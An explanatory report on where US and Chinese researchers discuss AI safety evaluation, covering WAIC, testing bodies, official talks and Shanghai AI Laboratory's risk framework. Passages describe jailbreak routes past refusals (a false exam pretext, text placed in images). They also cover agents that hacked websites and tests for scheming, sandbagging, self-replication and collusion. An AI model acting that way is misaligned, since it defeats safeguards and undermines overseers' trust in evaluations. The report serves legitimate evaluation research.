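# Conferences and forums where US and Chinese researchers discuss AI safety evaluation

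## What safety evaluation is, and why researchers discuss it at conferences

Safety evaluation means testing an AI model or system for dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies or weak safeguards. Researchers in the United States and China both do this work, and they discuss it with each other mainly at the World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai, the annual conference of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), small invitation-only scientific meetings, and workshops within large machine-learning conferences such as NeurIPS. Here, "US researcher" means someone who works in the United States, whatever their nationality, and "Chinese researcher" means someone who works in China.

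### A test for cyberattacks

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model can help with a cyberattack. The tester can't try it on a real company, so they build a small imitation of a company network on isolated machines, leave a known flaw in one server and hide a short string of text behind it. The model gets a written goal and a command line. If it returns the right string, the run counts as a success. A few dozen such tasks with a scoring rule make a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing models.

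The scoring leaves little room for dispute, but the score depends heavily on how the tester sets up the run. If the prompt only states the goal, the model may search the network aimlessly, while a prompt that also mentions which server to examine can save it most of the work. Tools matter at least as much. A model that can only write text needs a person to run its commands and report the results, whereas a model with a terminal, a network scanner and notes on what it has already tried can correct its own mistakes.

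The reported success rate also depends on how many attempts the tester allows. Suppose a model succeeds in one run out of ten. The tester would report 10% with one attempt, but 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, with ten independent attempts if any success counts as solving the task. Both figures are valid, but the higher one is more relevant if an attacker can retry without penalty, and the lower one if the first failed attempt would set off an alarm.

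Testers choose whether to leave a model's safeguards on, and this choice confuses outsiders more often than any other. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add separate filters that block dangerous questions or answers. A test with these safeguards on measures what an ordinary user could get out of the product, while a test with them off measures what the model is able to do, which is roughly what someone who got around the safeguards could get. A model that refuses every task scores zero with the safeguards on but might do very well with them off, so a reader learns almost nothing from "the model failed the cyber test" without knowing which set-up the tester used.

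Even a careful test measures something narrower than what people want to know. A model that breaks into an undefended toy network may still be unable to break into a bank. A success is still more informative than a failure, since a failure may only mean that the tester wrote a poor prompt, and the model could succeed next month with a better one.

### Why compare methods across the Pacific

US and Chinese researchers don't always mean the same thing by "safety". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) found that Chinese institutions test for a wide range of things, from outputs the government considers harmful to China's image to whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. They report that the government institutes in the United States and Britain test for things like offensive cyber capabilities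 and dual-use biology. A single "safety score" could therefore combine a chemical test that an American evaluator would recognize with an unfamiliar test about national image.

Loss of control is harder still. The term covers situations in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, but a tester has to decide which observable behaviours count as steps towards them. People close to the governments worry about this problem too. In the autumn of 2026 the commentary account 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* ("What the US and China will discuss in their November AI dialogue"), argued that the two sides have nothing to coordinate until they settle what counts as a "major risk" and which model behaviours amount to serious loss of control.

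Reproducibility is a more ordinary scientific problem, and probably the one that conferences can do most about. If a score is published without the prompts, tools, number of attempts and state of the safeguards, another team can't repeat the test or tell why its own score differs. Singer and colleagues remark that the quality and nature of the Chinese evaluations are sometimes unclear. US developers have a similar problem, since outsiders can't rerun a test on a model that the company hasn't released. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who heads Tsinghua University's School of Artificial Intelligence, told a meeting in July 2026 that open methods, shared standards and reproducible evaluations build trust, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University, 2026).

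The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone, in any country, could download its trained parameters and run it, along with any weaknesses in its safeguards. China has since introduced new export controls on AI, but Wagner and Lindblad (2026) judged in October 2026 that the controls were "not the end of open weight" in *AI Safety in China*, a newsletter from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI.

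AI agents, which carry out tasks online with little supervision, can also cause trouble in another country even if nobody there has installed them. The Straits Times reported in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. The article cites the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who pointed out that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would assure the other that the attack was not deliberate. A test that both sides understood would give their experts some shared evidence about what such agents do when nobody has told them to attack, though it would not settle that question.

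### What testers keep to themselves

Much of an evaluation never reaches a conference, and some of the reasons would hold even if the two countries were close allies. Published test questions tend to end up in the training data of later models, which may then score well from memory. A working exploit is dangerous to publish because attackers could use it. To measure a model properly, evaluators also need prompts that reliably get around its refusals, but attackers could use the same prompts if they were published.

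Companies also keep results on unreleased models confidential, and governments have secrets too. A US executive order of June 2026 set up a classified process for deciding which systems count as "covered frontier models", as Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) describe in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Rivalry is another reason for these discussions. In July 2026, former officials argued that AI safety talks with China give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). That is a sensible argument to put to sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese researchers a fairly good reason to say less. US researchers have to assume that someone in Beijing has thought of the same benefit for China. A detailed account of where a model's safeguards fail helps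 people fix them, but it also helps a rival exploit them.

Researchers can still describe the kind of task, the scoring rule, how many attempts the model got, whether the safeguards were on and what sort of mistakes it made. That is enough for another team to build its own version of the test without seeing the original questions.

### Who does the testing

China's counterpart to the foreign AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which its founders launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Eight institutions lead the Institute's list of founders:

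- Peking University
- Tsinghua University
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation
- BAAI
- the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)
- Shanghai AI Laboratory
- Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID)

The last of these, CCID, differs from the others because it is under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and has done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there either to provide coordination and support or to represent the interests of industrial development among people who work on safety.

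CnAISDA is a network, not an agency. Singer and colleagues concluded in 2025 that its main job was to represent China abroad and that it did not itself test frontier models. They found its leaders' claim of government support credible but could not determine the exact relationship. The network is centred on Tsinghua, where it has its address and telephone number and where two of its best-known figures work: Yao and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's State Council. Using a network lets the government avoid choosing one existing institution over the others. The people with test results to discuss with foreign evaluators work at the member institutions.

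CAICT, a state think tank, runs safety benchmarks. At a UN summit in Geneva in July 2026, it invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation capabilities and benchmarking resources. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes safety evaluations of AI models. Concordia AI, which is not among the association's listed founders, convenes forums and tries to evaluate models independently through its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform.

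The US government's tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Tanner and colleagues report that CAISI has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, all announced in May 2026, to evaluate their models before release, and older agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Its position is less secure than these agreements suggest, because the June order gives NIST only a consultative role. The order asks developers to voluntarily give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and puts the Treasury and two security agencies in the lead. It is unclear whether CAISI will be able to use this access for its testing.

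The large US developers exchange safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. University groups, including those at Stanford and Berkeley, build public benchmarks. They can often publish more of their methods than the companies because they usually have no unreleased product to protect.

CAISI and CnAISDA are official counterparts, but CAISI tests models and CnAISDA mostly represents China. A CAISI engineer who wants to debate scoring rules would do better to talk to someone from CAICT or Shanghai AI Laboratory, and a conference is an easy place to find them.

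### Forums, closed rooms and workshops

A public forum is a programme of speeches and panels in front of an audience. One example is Concordia AI's Frontier and Agentic AI Safety Forum at WAIC in July 2026, with the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Xue Lan among the speakers. Forums are good at spreading vocabulary. When speakers from both countries use terms like "red lines" (levels of risk that no one should cross) and "yellow lines" (earlier warning levels that call for closer testing or safeguards), those terms start to appear in other people's papers and policy drafts. But speakers describe their methods only in outline, and because they know who might be listening, they are unlikely to show data that their employers have not cleared.

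At a closed-door meeting the organisers choose who comes, often under the Chatham House rule, which lets participants report what people said but not who said it. An evaluator can admit there that a test didn't work, or explain roughly how a model got past one, and people who have only read each other's papers can get to know each other well enough to exchange phone numbers. But people outside the meeting can't tell who held which view. Tanner and colleagues' summary of one such dialogue, held in July 2026, reports general agreement that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the AI safety institutes, but doesn't let a reader find out whether the people agreeing were regulators, academics or the companies that independent evaluators would be testing.

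"Closed-door" also covers very different kinds of meeting, from a dozen scientists around a table for two days to a much larger evening event. CnAISDA organised the July meeting at which Yao spoke as a closed-door evening during WAIC, with evaluation methods and the mutual recognition of standards on the agenda. More than 70 people attended, including members of a US delegation and science officials from foreign embassies. It seems unlikely that anyone would describe an unpatched weakness to a room of that size. The Institute's public account names the main speakers and lists the topics of the open discussion, but does not record who argued what.

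A peer-reviewed workshop is a one-day meeting on a single theme within a machine-learning conference, run by volunteers who competed for the slot. Researchers submit papers for peer review, and those whose papers are accepted give talks or present posters and answer questions. Workshops are the best of these meetings for sharing methods and data, because a paper on a new benchmark is of little use without a description of the tasks, and many authors also release their code. Anyone attending can ask a presenter about details, such as why the model got ten attempts instead of one. However, the review is usually lighter than for the main conference, and the format favours people whose employers let them publish, which gives university researchers an advantage over government testers.

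### The official talks

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, TAG24 reported in *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The first round took place in the United States in September, as part of the two countries' trade consultations, according to the Global Times article *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). At their Washington summit later that month, the two leaders agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

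Testing is now nominally on the official agenda. On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the governments to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", as quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After meeting Xi again in Shenzhen, Trump announced on 20 November that the two would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but did not say what they would contain or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). The governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue gets under way").

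Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng chaired the September round. Unlike researchers at a workshop, officials at that level can commit their governments, but they still depend on someone to work out the definitions. Before the Shenzhen meeting, the fund manager Stephen Wu told the news agency AFP that the real questions about the incident channel were whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end.

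## The World AI Conference in Shanghai: organisation and attendance

The World AI Conference is a trade fair, a diplomatic summit and a very large programme of talks, held over three or four days every July. The notes to the Sinica podcast episode *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026), with two American analysts who had just attended, describe it as "Shanghai's baby", unlike the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen, which China's internet regulator runs. But the central government has been involved from the start. When city officials introduced the conference in 2018, they said that the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology were among the bodies that had approved it and were co-hosting, according to Thome's *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (2026).

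Most visitors come for the exhibition. Fortune (2024) reported 500 exhibitors and more than 300,000 attendees at the 2024 event. In 2026, more than 1,100 companies took part and in-person visits passed 400,000, according to Sixth Tone's *At World AI Forum, Four Signs China's AI Industry Is Growing Up*. Sinica's notes list only about 200,000 tickets for the 2026 event, so many people probably came on more than one day. Researchers who test AI models are a tiny part of this crowd. An American who attended may have shared a stage with senior Chinese officials or only toured the exhibition.

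### From the opening ceremony to the side rooms

The central government controls the most senior events. The premier or president speaks at the opening ceremony, and the main forum that follows is in effect an extension of it, backed by several ministries, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) explains. The conference also includes a meeting for foreign governments, where in 2025 China's science minister, a vice foreign minister and the mayor of Shanghai addressed representatives of more than 30 countries and international organisations.

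Chinese institutions organise the plenary sessions. Of the two in 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory ran the one on scientific frontiers with a district government and an academic alliance, and CnAISDA ran the one on development and safety. Officials were also prominent at both. A vice-minister of science and technology spoke at the first, and Shanghai's executive vice-mayor and a director from the National Development and Reform Commission, the central government's economic planning body, were among the speakers at the second.

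The conference also had more than 100 smaller forums in 2025. The 2026 conference had nearly 160 forums in total, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). Universities, companies and non-profit groups organise the smaller forums. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026) describes one with more than 300 people in the room. The Institute organised it with an international industry association and a hub of the United Nations University. Its speakers included a former president of Mongolia, a vice-president of Huawei and Paul Triolo, a partner at the American advisory firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group.

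Private meetings also take place alongside the conference, and foreign organisations can host them as well as attend. In 2025 Concordia AI held a workshop on early warning and crisis coordination for advanced AI under the Chatham House rule. Its co-hosts were the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank, two groups from Oxford and two from Tsinghua. CnAISDA's evening session on evaluation in 2026 is another of these private meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a separate series, met in Shanghai just before the 2025 conference opened.

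In practice, it seems that almost anyone who runs a session can invite foreign speakers. They appear at every level, from the main forum to events run by a single university institute. The organisers list these guests in their accounts but do not explain what approval, if any, the invitations needed. An American evaluator with no government connections would probably get an invitation through a Chinese institute that knows their work, since the state chooses the opening ceremony's speakers for other purposes.

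The layers are also physically separate. Samm Sacks, an American specialist in Chinese technology policy, wrote that in 2026 the leadership speeches took place across the street from the crowded exhibition hall. She found that officials and academics used careful language in these speeches, while the smaller sessions she attended went further into practical questions, such as whether AI agents from different countries should be able to work together. Her comments and Arcesati's appear in *Forum*, a collection of specialists' views on the 2026 conference from Stanford's DigiChina project.

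### From a premier to a president

No official of the premier's rank had attended the conference before 2024. That July, Premier Li Qiang, who is second to Xi Jinping in the Chinese hierarchy, gave the opening remarks, and Shanghai's Communist Party secretary, Chen Jining, announced a "Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance" (Concordia AI, 2024). China also held its first ministerial roundtable at the conference, where more than 30 countries discussed topics including AI safety, according to Wagner and Lindblad. The three main forums covered global governance, industrial development and scientific frontiers.

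Li returned in 2025, and the conference held its first plenary on safety. The three-hour session was CnAISDA's first major public activity since its launch. Its most specific result was an updated set of voluntary safety commitments, signed by 22 Chinese companies. At the session, Huo Fupeng, the director from the planning commission, also partly answered a question that Singer and colleagues had left open about CnAISDA's relationship with the government. He said that the founding institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI noted that no official had publicly confirmed this before. "Support" can mean many things, and Huo did not say who, if anyone, in the government directs the network.

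Xi gave the keynote himself on 17 July 2026. He had sent a letter to the first conference in 2018 but had never attended. South China Morning Post (2026) reported that he spoke moments after Donald Trump had attacked Beijing in a prime-time national broadcast. Xi's speech carried more weight than Li's in 2025 because everyone could examine it, whereas the government did not publish Li's remarks in full. Arcesati said the speech contained Xi's first known reference to AI-specific loss-of-control risks, though she was not sure that he meant what safety researchers abroad mean by the term.

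This rise in rank did not bring a matching rise in the number of safety sessions, at least at first. Concordia AI counted 15 forums on AI safety and governance in 2024 and 16 in 2025, when they made up fewer than one in six of the more than 100 smaller forums on the programme. Because the count includes governance, some of these sessions probably had nothing to do with testing models. Sixth Tone gave a rougher indication for 2026, reporting that AI applications had the most forums and computing power the second most. Safety therefore ranked third at best that year, although China's president talked about it on the main stage.

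### Who comes from the United States

American business was more visible in the early years. Elon Musk debated the future of AI with Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, in 2019. Qu's *China's biggest AI conference kicks off this week* reported that by 2023 Qualcomm was the only US sponsor. Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Tesla were still due to attend, but OpenAI was not. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (2025) describes the conference before 2025 as "almost exclusively domestic". That seems too strong for the exhibition and the celebrity speakers, but it may be fair for the safety sessions. When Concordia AI announced the line-up of its own forum in 2024, it led with a former president of the Chinese company Baidu and with Yoshua Bengio, who works in Montreal.

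The American presence in 2025 was broad and fairly senior. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University joined a main-forum panel with Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Turing Award winner David Patterson took part in the safety plenary. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Craig Mundie, Microsoft's former chief research and strategy officer, also attended. Commercial exhibitors included Amazon Web Services, whose booth appears in a China Daily (2025) photograph.

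The large US AI developers had little visible presence. Concordia AI's recap identifies no one as an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The only link to Musk's company xAI is Dan Hendrycks, who runs the non-profit Center for AI Safety and advises xAI. He signed the statement from the scientists' dialogue that preceded the conference. His signature is weak evidence that xAI sent anyone, and a list of speakers would not show engineers who attended only as audience members.

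Thome argues that US representation has declined as the conference has become more international. She notes that none of the well-known Western technologists and former officials who spoke in earlier years, including Schmidt, Henry Kissinger and Geoffrey Hinton, was there in 2026. The list is weaker evidence than it appears, because Kissinger died in 2023 and Hinton, who works in Canada, seems to have visited China for the first time only in 2025. But the absence of visitors like Schmidt and Mundie does matter, because former executives can call the people who now run American companies.

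Many of the Americans whose names are public from the 2026 conference study China professionally. Triolo and Alvin Wang Graylin, both affiliated with the Asia Society, described their visits in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), and Sacks also attended. *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026), a press release carried by Daily News, mentions the Turing Award winner John Hopcroft, of Cornell University, at a flagship forum. Wagner and Lindblad's newsletter lists Alondra Nelson, an American scholar and former White House science adviser, at Concordia AI's forum. Neither Hopcroft nor Nelson is known mainly for testing models. An engineer from Shanghai AI Laboratory who wanted to compare scoring rules with an American counterpart would have had few obvious people to look for.

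US officials are even harder to identify among the attendees. The Institute for AI International Governance at Tsinghua University reports that a US delegation and science officials from embassies attended CnAISDA's evening session, but it does not specify whether the delegation represented the government, a think tank or a group of companies, or which embassies the officials came from. Neither group's presence therefore proves that the US government sent anyone.

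Announcements and programmes also make it hard to tell who attended in person and who appeared by video. A week before the 2026 conference, Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 takes AI beyond conference halls* (2026) listed the Berkeley chemist Omar Yaghi among the expected laureates, which doesn't establish that he came. It is unclear whether Nelson spoke in person or by video. The firmest evidence of attendance is usually something else the visitor did on the trip. Schmidt and Mundie met Chen Jining in Shanghai in 2025, and Sacks and Triolo recorded their podcast in Beijing on their way from the 2026 event. The difference matters because attendees can't approach a video speaker after the talk to ask how they ran a test.

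The Shanghai Municipal Government counted more than 1,200 guests from over 30 countries and regions at the 2025 conference (*International award winners among Shanghai audience for World AI Conference*, 2025). For 2026, it counted 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign guest speakers, but did not break the figure down by country.

### A stage for diplomacy

Thome sees the conference mainly as a way for China to present its vision of AI to the world, and the largest result of 2026, the founding of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), supports her view. Li proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the 2025 opening, with few details beyond a tentative headquarters in Shanghai and broad aims such as closing the gap between rich and poor countries in AI. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before that year's conference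 opened. The foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed for China, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended.

WAICO is an intergovernmental body whose founders reportedly include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Serbia. No major Western democracy has joined. At the conference, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years, as well as cooperation centres with the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, writing alongside Arcesati, called WAICO a bid to compete with the United States over global AI governance. She said she would not be convinced it was gaining traction until a broader range of countries signed up.

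Graylin takes a more favourable view of WAICO. He thinks China's motive is competitive but that the programme of training and access to computing largely matches what the UN wants to fund. He suggests that the United States could take part in technical work on evaluation standards without joining. That is possible in principle, but WAICO's announced programme concerns training and capacity. WAICO would also have trouble setting standards for testing frontier models without the United States, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do most of their work there.

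There is also a good case for the conference as a working venue. Yicai Global's *Shanghai to Host Record-Size 2026 WAIC With 300 Global Product Debuts* (2026) reported that the conference added its first academic conference in 2026, chaired by Yao and with more than 280 submitted papers. AI Frontiers noted that the 2025 event gave CnAISDA a chance to engage its foreign counterparts. Triolo, who attended in both years, saw people from Shanghai AI Laboratory, Tsinghua, CAICT and the main Chinese developers together in technical workshops and international dialogues in 2026. Without being asked, several of the people Graylin talked to brought up an international standard for safety evaluation modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

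These are the impressions of visitors who favour engagement, and much in Graylin's own notes tempers them. His contacts near the regulators mostly understood "safety" as security and control of information, and he found that Chinese developers generally treated it as compliance with rules. People were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep an agreement.

The opening ceremony and most government announcements fit the diplomatic reading, while the scientific work happens in small sessions that few reporters attend. The diplomacy and the science also depend on each other. Concordia AI points out that the conference has become a hub for workshops because so many experts are in one city at once, and the political backing surely helps draw them. This suits American evaluators as long as the people choosing the guests want Americans there. As the main programme focuses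 more on developing countries, the small sessions may become a more important reason for American scientists to attend.

### What became of the shared testing platforms

The conference's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan allows a more direct check on whether Shanghai's declarations lead to work on evaluation. The safety measures in its 13 proposals include developing risk testing and evaluation systems, with shared platforms for mutually recognised AI safety testing. Mutual recognition means that an institution in one country accepts another country's test result without repeating the test. If CAICT measured how much a model helped with making a chemical weapon, for example, an American evaluator would accept the result as if CAISI had produced it. This would be reasonable only if the two institutions agreed on the whole test set-up and each could check that the other had followed it.

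A weakness of the plan was that it came out in the name of the conference, not directly from the central government. Concordia AI also could find no public mention of a government body that would carry it out.

A year later the idea was still under discussion, including at CnAISDA's evening session. Graylin heard a similar proposal at a session on cooperation over artificial general intelligence, where speakers took as their model the 1972 agreement by which the United States and the Soviet Union reduced the danger of incidents at sea. The United States and China would need a shared vocabulary for incidents, agreed thresholds for responding to them and test suites that both accept, but not common laws. The proposal is attractive partly because the 1972 agreement was between adversaries who expected to remain so, but nobody reported that work on such a test suite had begun.

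At the 2025 opening ceremony, the organisers launched a Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Key global AI governance initiatives unveiled at WAIC 2025*, 2025). For the 2026 conference the centre, which is at Fudan University, reviewed the year since the plan in a report, *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*. In it, Yao Xu (2026) argues that governance has moved on from principles to building capacity and carrying out projects. The report's summary of China's contributions lists open-source models, training, digital infrastructure and industrial applications. It also mentions safety evaluation tools, as one of the things that developing countries need help to build, but does not mention a shared testing platform.

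One testing scheme with international backing started at the 2026 conference. At the forum of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, the International AI Governance Association and a Chinese vehicle-testing company launched a programme to assess and rate the safety of AI in cars, covering automated driving, cockpit systems and the cloud services behind them. Cars are probably an easier place to begin than unreleased AI models, because a good rating can help a manufacturer sell more cars, while the developer of an unreleased model would have to give a foreign tester access to something it wants to keep secret.

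## What was said about safety testing in Shanghai, 2024 to 2026

On 5 July 2024, people from three organisations that test models, or coordinate testing, described their methods in the same session at the World AI Conference, where most speakers discuss AI safety in general terms. Concordia AI had made testing one of the four themes of its Frontier AI Safety and Governance Forum. Chris Meserole represented the Frontier Model Forum, the US industry body. Communications of the ACM lists its members as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese speakers were Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI research institute, and Qiao Yu, an assistant director of Shanghai AI Laboratory.

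### The testing session of July 2024

Meserole gave an overview of four types of evaluation and five good practices. Concordia AI's account explains only the practices. Two of them concern how testers prompt the model. A model may answer a question in one wording and refuse it in another, so a score from a single wording is unreliable. Testers should also try both normal use and adversarial use, in which someone tries to get around the safeguards. For example, a model that refuses a direct request for a poison recipe may provide one to a user who claims to be writing a chemistry exam.

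He also advised testers to assess whole systems, not only the models inside them. This has become more important since 2024 because many products now give a model web search, a terminal and memory. A developer who tests the model without these tools isn't testing the product that customers use.

The most demanding practice was to measure marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what people could already do without it, for example with a web search. If 30 out of 100 volunteers can plan a dangerous experiment with only a search engine, and 36 out of another 100 can do it with a search engine and a model, the model adds six percentage points. A tester who had no search-engine-only group would have reported 36%. The six-point difference could easily be due to chance, because groups of this size would differ by at least that much over a third of the time even if the model made no difference. A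 convincing result needs many more volunteers, which makes such studies slow and expensive.

The last practice was to think carefully about how transparent to be, since a published test is easier to check but also easier to train on. The Frontier Model Forum published the brief *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* on 31 July, 26 days after the session, so the audience in Shanghai had probably already heard much of its content.

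Wei said that testers' understanding of models was not keeping up with the models' capabilities. He introduced CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark, which that quarter focused on social ethics and on "red lines or bottom lines" in developing and using AI. Qiao said his laboratory was studying how to align several interacting AI agents and was building test data for models that handle images as well as text. A text-only test of a single model would miss problems in both areas. For example, a model might refuse a typed request but comply when the same words appear in a photograph. The laboratory was also helping to write a Chinese standard on the process and rules for evaluating generative AI.

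In the discussion that followed, the speakers, joined by Xiong Deyi of Tianjin University and Singapore's chief AI officer, Ruimin He, agreed that existing evaluation methods were insufficient and ad hoc. Qiao said researchers still understood little about the risks of large models and called for more rigorous tools. Wei argued that outside testers provide a public good because they can reduce the cost of safety for the whole industry. Wei may well be right, although CAICT is itself an outside tester and would benefit if companies agreed.

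Meserole called for a "shared vocabulary" and gave "red-teaming" as an example of a term that needs a common definition. One laboratory might use it to mean that experts spent weeks trying to break a model, while another might use it to mean an automated run through a list of known tricks. If both say they red-teamed their models, a reader will assume they did similar work.

An earlier panel at the forum gave reasons not to treat a good safety score as proof that a model is safe. Its members included Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley, and Shao Jing, who leads large-model safety at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The panellists agreed that existing alignment techniques, the training methods developers use to make models behave as intended, could not ensure that models were safe. Song stressed how easily deliberate attacks defeat these techniques.

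### What CAICT tests and what it publishes

The original version of CAICT's benchmark had three parts: content safety, adversarial safety and application safety. CAICT's published work became narrower in the year after the Shanghai session. In 2025 it published results only on hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and on the security of coding models, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

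CAICT released the much broader Version 2.0 on 10 February 2026. It adds tests for frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. It also adds tests for particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport, and for agents and the platforms they run on. An American evaluator would recognise most of the frontier items, but would have found the 2024 emphasis on social ethics less familiar.

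The first results of 2026 covered agents that run on a user's device. CAICT found that these agents rarely produced harmful content, but many did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. This supports Meserole's advice about testing systems, since an agent may delete someone's files without writing anything offensive. The categories CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new risks, and Concordia AI could not tell when CAICT would test the rest and publish the results.

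CAICT has also tended to publish its results without naming the models. This may make companies more willing to take part, but an American team that wanted to repeat a test would not know which model to download. CAICT acknowledged in its January 2026 report on AI safety governance that testing is becoming harder as the sources of risk grow more complex, and CAICT could remove one difficulty by naming the models it tests.

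### How the yellow and red lines work

At the 2024 conference, Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed a "45-degree law", under which each gain in AI capability should come with an equal gain in safety. The name refers to the diagonal on a graph of capability against safety. He also suggested setting yellow and red lines. The law is hard to apply because nobody has a common unit for measuring capability and safety.

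The laboratory and Concordia AI turned the two lines into a procedure in their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, which they released at the 2025 conference. Concordia AI calls it China's first comprehensive framework for severe risks from general-purpose models. The procedure begins with the choice of a risk area. There are seven:

- cyber offence
- biological and chemical risks
- persuasion and manipulation
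- uncontrolled AI research and development by AI systems
- strategic deception and scheming
- self-replication
- collusion between AI systems

For each area, the testers work out how harm could occur by considering where someone would deploy the model, who or what could be the source of the threat, and which of the model's abilities would make the harm possible. In a cyberattack, for example, a criminal group might use a model that has a command line and internet access and is skilled at finding and exploiting flaws. This matters because whether an ability is dangerous can depend on the setting.

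The testers then decide where the two lines go. To illustrate with the same example, they might draw the yellow line at breaking into a practice network with known flaws, and the red line at doing the same, without human help, to a well-defended network like a real company's. Developers should fix both lines before they see the results, or they will be tempted to move one that their model has just crossed.

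The result puts the model in a green, yellow or red zone. The developer can release a green-zone model for ordinary use and keep monitoring it. A yellow-zone model needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If the model is in the red zone, the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The framework is a guideline and sets no penalty for developers that ignore it.

US developers use a similar idea under a different name. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, compares the policies of twelve developers, none of them Chinese. It describes capability thresholds as levels at which a model's abilities would pose severe risk and require new safeguards. The severity resembles that of a red line, but the required response is closer to what the Shanghai framework prescribes for yellow. If an American tells a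 Chinese colleague that a model has "crossed the threshold", the colleague needs to ask what the developer must do next.

### The test of 18 models

Shanghai AI Laboratory applied the framework to 18 advanced models and published the results in a long technical report, to which Concordia AI's technical staff contributed. None of the models crossed a red line. The results differed a good deal between risk areas:

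| Risk area | Result for the 18 models |
|---|---|
| Cyber offence | All below the yellow line |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | All below the yellow line |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical risks | Testers could not rule out yellow for most models |

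The laboratory's summary of the results does not assign collusion to a zone. The yellow results in self-replication and deception came from reasoning models, which work through a problem in many written steps before answering. That could be because long planning helps with both, although these models also tend to be newer and generally more capable.

The models got the most yellow results on persuasion because they were effective at influencing people. It is hard to draw a line in this area, since talking someone out of a false belief takes much the same skill as talking them into one. A yellow result shows that a model has this skill but doesn't show how people will use it.

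For biology and chemistry, a low score on questions about laboratory work would suggest that a model couldn't help much with a weapon, if the tester had prompted it well. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model may know what a textbook says about a procedure and still be unable to help a beginner whose experiment keeps failing. The laboratory said it would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessments before it could claim more.

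The results also cover only models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the finding of "all below the yellow line" for cyber offence can't be used to judge the models of late 2026. The laboratory published an update, F1.5, in February 2026. Its testers gave models a self-replication task with limited resources, tried out ways of reducing the risks they found, and observed how OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, behaved on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

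AI45Lab, the laboratory's project site for this work, lists both the capability and the propensity for self-replication in the updated framework. A tester can measure capability by telling a model to copy itself to another machine and seeing whether it succeeds. To measure propensity, the tester has to give the model some other task and see whether it copies itself unprompted. A model could succeed in the first test and never copy itself in the second. The scheming tests cover sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly. If models learned to do that, every capability score in the table above would be suspect.

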